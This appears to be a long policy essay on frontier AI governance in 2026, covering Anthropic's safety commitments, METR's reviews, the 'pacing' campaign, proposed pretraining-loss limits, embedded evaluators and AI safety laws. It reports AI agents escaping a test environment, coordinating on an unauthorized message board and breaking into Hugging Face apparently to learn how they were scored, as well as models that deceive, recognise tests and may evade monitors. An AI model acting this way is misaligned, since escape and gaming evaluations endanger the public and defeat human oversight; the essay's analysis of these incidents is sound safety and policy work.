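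The Trust has been weaker in practice than this description suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, counted seven board seats in early October. The Trust could fill four but had filled only three, so its appointees had no majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The agreement governing the Trust is secret, but loops presumes it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust did not prevent the February revision, though its members may well have agreed with the change.

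### What outsiders have found

Anthropic now relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which it assesses its own models every three to six months. The August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also disclosed a gap in the filters against chemical and biological weapons that the company had missed for eleven months. Anthropic had counted such filters among the successes of its original policy.

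In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

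This kind of agreement should worry Anthropic, because the models' limited capability will no longer protect anyone once they improve. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. To its credit, it let the criticism appear without redactions.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* similarly found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. By November, METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed its threshold for this risk (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). A threshold is a poor trigger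 for a pause if experts with access to the company's private data cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

Outside reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In August OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). In October it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

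OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

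Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is right about the breach. Even if it is, its remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, as the three researchers said they feared.

Anthropic's critics also doubt that its approach would be enough even if the company carried it out well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He thinks Anthropic could succeed if AI safety problems are difficult but solvable with its present methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are much harder. Anthropic is nevertheless in a hurry. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

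### The argument for leading by example

Anthropic responds to such criticism by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can raise the standards of the others, which it calls a "race to the top". In this view, competitors face pressure to match the company's safeguards, and governments can copy its policies. The argument also applies to recruitment, since researchers who care about safety can leave an employer they distrust.

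The best evidence is the spread of policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks by law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the voluntary policies as a foundation for these rules.

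It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. ARC Evals, now METR, was already developing the idea with Paul Christiano, and Anthropic credited them in its first policy. The British government was promoting it too, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledged at the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted something similar anyway. The safeguards that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says that it could put its level 3 protections in place at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true of the higher levels.

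Jan Leike, who complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products", left for Anthropic in 2024, as did OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August of that year. These departures may have put pressure on OpenAI to improve, but they also left fewer people inside the company to argue for caution.

After the accidents of summer 2026, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which it blamed lax security and alignment failures for three incidents where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company described changes to its practices and planned an independent review by METR, which had published its investigation of OpenAI's agents days earlier. Outside investigation did spread from one company to the other in this case, though probably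 more because of the accidents than because of anyone's good example.

One company's example can also weaken other companies' commitments. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic cannot keep such a promise. Anthropic now holds that slowing down has to be a joint effort. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) even if its rivals do not, but it will not slow its development alone.

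## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development by agreement

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's view that companies must slow down together became a public campaign. Supporters call the aim "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without necessarily stopping development. By the end of November, the campaign had produced a public statement, two essays by Anthropic's chief executive and an accord that six companies signed at the White House. None of these legally requires any company to slow down.

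### From the Hugging Face break-in to a legislative outline

The campaign began after the July accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The campaign took its name from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released on 28 July. As a public appeal, it could not force developers to slow down.

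On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in had done little damage only because the agents were not more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, though this is one person's forecast. The underlying problem extends beyond OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had counted four break-ins by its own models by late September, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

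Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two were requests to competitors and governments. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company also publicly supported slowing down, which falls short of committing to it.

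Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but only if companies used it for alignment research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

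1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

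The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast they may advance, and each company's own board still makes the final decision on safety. The Accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the goal as achieved.

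In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes that companies wait for some time after training a new model before using internal models capable of advancing the frontier to develop stronger ones. If each generation of AI took four months to build the next, a two-month wait would lengthen the cycle to six months and cut the pace by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

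The outline is not binding, but Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, though the right choices could make them very small.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether voluntary restraint can last depends on what each company would do if it trusted the others. Suppose a company and its rival face the same choice between holding back and racing. The table gives illustrative payoffs to the company.

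| Company | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in what a company gets by racing while its rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

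In the assurance game, racing alone brings only 3, so a company that is confident its rival will hold back will do the same. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better if p is above two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, and each of four rivals is independently 90 percent likely to hold back. The chance that all four do so is about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds needed.

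Whether a company faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A company that sees a one in six chance of catastrophe from racing alone can expect 5 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. At an even chance, it can expect 3 and faces an assurance game. The change comes at one in three. Alarming incidents can therefore make agreement easier, but one company that considers the danger slight may keep the others racing, much as hostile teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model abandon precautions.

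Inspection can help in both games. In an assurance game, it gives companies the confidence they need that their rivals are complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, it shortens the time during which a company gains by cheating. Suppose the companies receive the table's payoffs every month for a year, and the rival starts racing as soon as it discovers a breach. A company that cheats undetected for d months gets 5d + 2(12 − d), whereas it would get 48 if both companies complied. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if it stays secret for more than eight months. The calculation fails if a shorter lead is enough to win outright, which is why breakout is such a worry.

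Public statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are in, because even a company that intends to race benefits from persuading its rivals to hold back. Actions that put a company at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". If so, at least one leading company will sometimes hold back without an agreement. But the essay names no outside body that verified the pause, so rivals had to take OpenAI's word for it.

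### What a limit would measure

Companies can't keep to a limit on progress unless they can measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as the measure.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing well at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems.

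OpenAI measures loss on a private collection of its own code. According to The Rupture Brief, this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which he expects to become less reliable.

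There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and a little over five months at the recent one. The acceleration may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it and that OpenAI admits its test collection is small.

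Loss has an advantage over training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit on compute could leave much of that progress unrestricted.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit on its own. The first is that it misses everything a model gains after pretraining. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests:

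| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss alone would have done very little to slow OpenAI in that period.

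Kaplan also worries about manipulation. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. It could then evade the limit with almost no sacrifice.

His third objection is that a limit could make development more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will learn to pursue the wrong things. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of artificial environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

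Nobody can compare the companies' losses directly either, because each company measures its loss on different code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. Comparing those two figures would make the second model look much closer to the limit.

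Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They are more concerned about manipulation. For example, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite, though it might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in method.

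They also describe a problem called overhang. If companies are not allowed to train models beyond the limit but keep discovering better methods, they accumulate unused progress. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Overhang affects almost every way of slowing AI, since a company that shifts computing power away from capabilities research can also shift it back.

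Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that an imperfect standard would gain some time and that companies could improve it later. They would like the limit much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They make a good case that the limit would lower the risk, but they also think that reinforcement learning alone might turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Such systems could probably build even smarter ones without crossing the limit.

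Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make tests of their behaviour less trustworthy. Loss is probably less vulnerable to that problem, which is a reason to use it together with Kaplan's measures.

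### Evaluators inside the companies

Each of these measures needs someone to check that it is followed. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

Outside testers usually see much less. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days when it assessed the model before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

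METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research came closer to what Amodei has in mind. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

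The evaluators learned things that the public could not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public statement gave readers little idea of how close the company was to 2, although it was not exactly false.

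Even with this access, METR could not measure the pace of progress precisely. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If a law limited the rate of progress, a company could dispute an alleged breach by citing a different method.

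Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence from the public. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it well.

Secrecy of this kind is a problem for any agreement among competitors. A company may have to show how fast it is improving to prove that it is holding back, and its rivals can learn from the same information how to improve. One solution is to give the full evidence to a government body with a duty of confidentiality and publish only its verdict. The evaluators would still need the power to act on what they found. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR can only report its findings, and Anthropic decides how much of the evidence METR may publish.

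### Antitrust, motives, Washington and China

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

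In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If the government set a common limit by law, the legal risk would be much smaller because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. Until then, each company's legally safest course is to make its own commitments separately. But separate commitments give each company less assurance that its rivals will hold back, and cooperation in an assurance game depends on that assurance.

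Another objection is that the campaign serves the companies' own interests. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A slowdown could protect the company's lead just as it sells shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

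How much a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its form. A ceiling on capability, like the one Pachocki proposes, restricts the most advanced company first and lets the others catch up. A limit on the rate of progress, like Amodei's speed limits, tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. The suspicion of self-interest is therefore more reasonable about rate limits. It doesn't show that the danger is small, since a company can profit from a true warning. But Anthropic's only firm commitment, to admit evaluators, is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down would be, so it is weak evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

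The White House is another obstacle. Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and praised the Accord as "tremendous self-policing". Amodei's second step needs government support for coordination that is legally difficult, and his November outline needs legislation. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the Accord's measures into law, and members of Congress have since put forward bills of their own. The Accord may make such a law easier to pass, or it may give politicians a reason to think they have already dealt with the problem.

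Competition from China limits what even a perfect agreement among American companies could achieve. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says that coordinated pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. But if American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, an eight-month American lead, the upper end of the estimate that Gan uses, would disappear in 16 months. The Americans would make eight months of progress in that time, so they would gain eight months for safety research but lose their entire lead.

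Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. To get that without losing its lead, the United States would have to widen the gap or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei wants it to try both, by keeping its restrictions on chip exports and seeking an agreement on safety. An American slowdown may not shrink the lead by the full year or two, since Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if those models improved more slowly. But the two policies could conflict, because the export restrictions are meant to keep China behind, which gives its government a reason to suspect any American proposal for mutual restraint. The two countries have agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which limits how fast anyone may build.

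## Safety laws, regulators and liability

A company that signed the White House Accord can abandon it without penalty, but a law binds every developer it covers, willing or not, until legislators change it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws for the most capable AI models, though New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed stronger laws.

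### What the laws require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
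| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Outside audit | None | None | None in the Act; the code asks for outside testing, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

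Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

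Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. This gives some legal force to the kind of promise companies used to make voluntarily. But the developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not forbid the change.

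Besides disclosure, the EU requires developers to test their models, reduce the systemic risks they find and protect the models against theft. Most of what developers report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

### The power to stop a model

None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban and a cut in the maximum fine to $3 million before the law was final.

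The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. This power is much less useful against a model that an American company keeps for its own research, and the July break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test.

The American government has held back models without a special law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Washington intervened twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials can evidently move fast when alarmed, but improvised interventions follow no published standard, so developers can't know in advance what they must do, and the public can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

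### The federal proposals

Three serious AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing programme for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, also uses independent assessors but requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

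Requiring approval for a model's release differs from giving officials the power to block it mainly when nobody is sure whether the model is safe. With only a power to block, officials must find enough evidence of danger in time to stop the release, whereas an approval rule prevents release until they are satisfied. Such uncertainty may become common, as with Anthropic's July models, where METR could not settle whether they had crossed a warning threshold. Whether a model is released would then depend on which rule applies. The drawback of requiring approval is that a slow or timid regulator could hold up useful models that are safe.

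The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal standards. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The Act would be the first federal bill to address recursive self-improvement directly, which testing finished models doesn't do.

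Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, most other measures would start only after 18 months.

None of the three bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

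The federal proposals have become friendlier to state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave the country less protected than it is now.

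Many people suspect that developers will shape such a law to suit themselves. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Officials might struggle to use such a power after an incident like the July break-in, which did little damage but revealed a serious danger.

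Axios reports a different worry, that strict certification would protect the largest companies from competition because they already have the lawyers and security teams to comply. That could well happen, but it is a weaker objection on safety grounds, since a few large developers are easier to supervise than many small ones.

### Whether the fines are large enough

In *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, an average of $50 billion each. The largest fine for a single violation in California is $1 million, which a developer with that average revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

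A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer can avoid a delay that would cost it $500 million, or 1 percent of a year's revenue, by hiding a fault. A fine of $1 million would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would, if the chance of having to pay it were above one in three.

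The American fines are not as weak as this comparison suggests. Publishing a framework costs little, so a small fine may be enough to make a company do it, and a state can fine several violations separately. A publicly traded company also risks lawsuits from investors if it lies about its safety practices. But no fine of this size will persuade a company to postpone a profitable model. The power to block the model is a much stronger deterrent because it takes away the profit.

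### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability requires a developer to compensate the people its models injure. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Officials don't have to know which safeguards work, because the developer has a strong reason to find out. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on another House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

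Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society should want the safeguard, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But a developer with $200 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only 0.5 percent of $200 billion, or $1 billion, to the developer, which will not pay $2 billion for it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst when the catastrophe would leave no courts or nobody to sue, because liability then gives the owners no reason to prevent it beyond their own wish to stay alive.

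Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Insurers would charge riskier developers more, so developers would pay for some of the danger before any accident. Insurers could also inspect developers and refuse to cover them without better safeguards, and unlike government inspectors, they would lose their own money if they were too lenient.

But insurers also have limited assets, and they have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Insurance for nuclear accidents, for example, can fall far short of the damage. American nuclear plant operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident, which together provide about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost roughly $190 billion. If an American accident cost that much, Congress would have to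 decide who paid the rest. An insurer whose losses are capped has no financial reason to consider damage above the cap, which could be nearly all of the danger from AI.

### Penalties for near misses

One response is to penalise near misses, while the company can still pay damages and people are still alive to collect them. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe too large to compensate. Suppose there are 100 such incidents for every catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. A penalty of $10 billion per incident would make developers pay for the full expected harm, and the largest developers could afford it.

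Nobody knows the real ratio, so courts would have to guess it. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, so a near miss that did little damage would bring only a small penalty unless legislators changed the rules. A large penalty would give companies a stronger reason to hide incidents, which makes mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection more important. The idea also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

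Some of the 2026 suits against OpenAI come close to this. On 16 November, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If California wins substantial penalties, developers will have reason to expect that an escape can be expensive even when it does little harm.

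Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other state attorneys general did so in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. These suits can make developers more careful in general, but they give a company reason to prevent injuries common enough to lead to lawsuits, and it might do that thoroughly while still neglecting the risk of a rare disaster.

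### How fast governments can act

A law could easily take effect when models are very different from those its drafters had in mind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce the duties for general-purpose models only from August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. Illinois's first audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect about 18 months after passage. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in that time.

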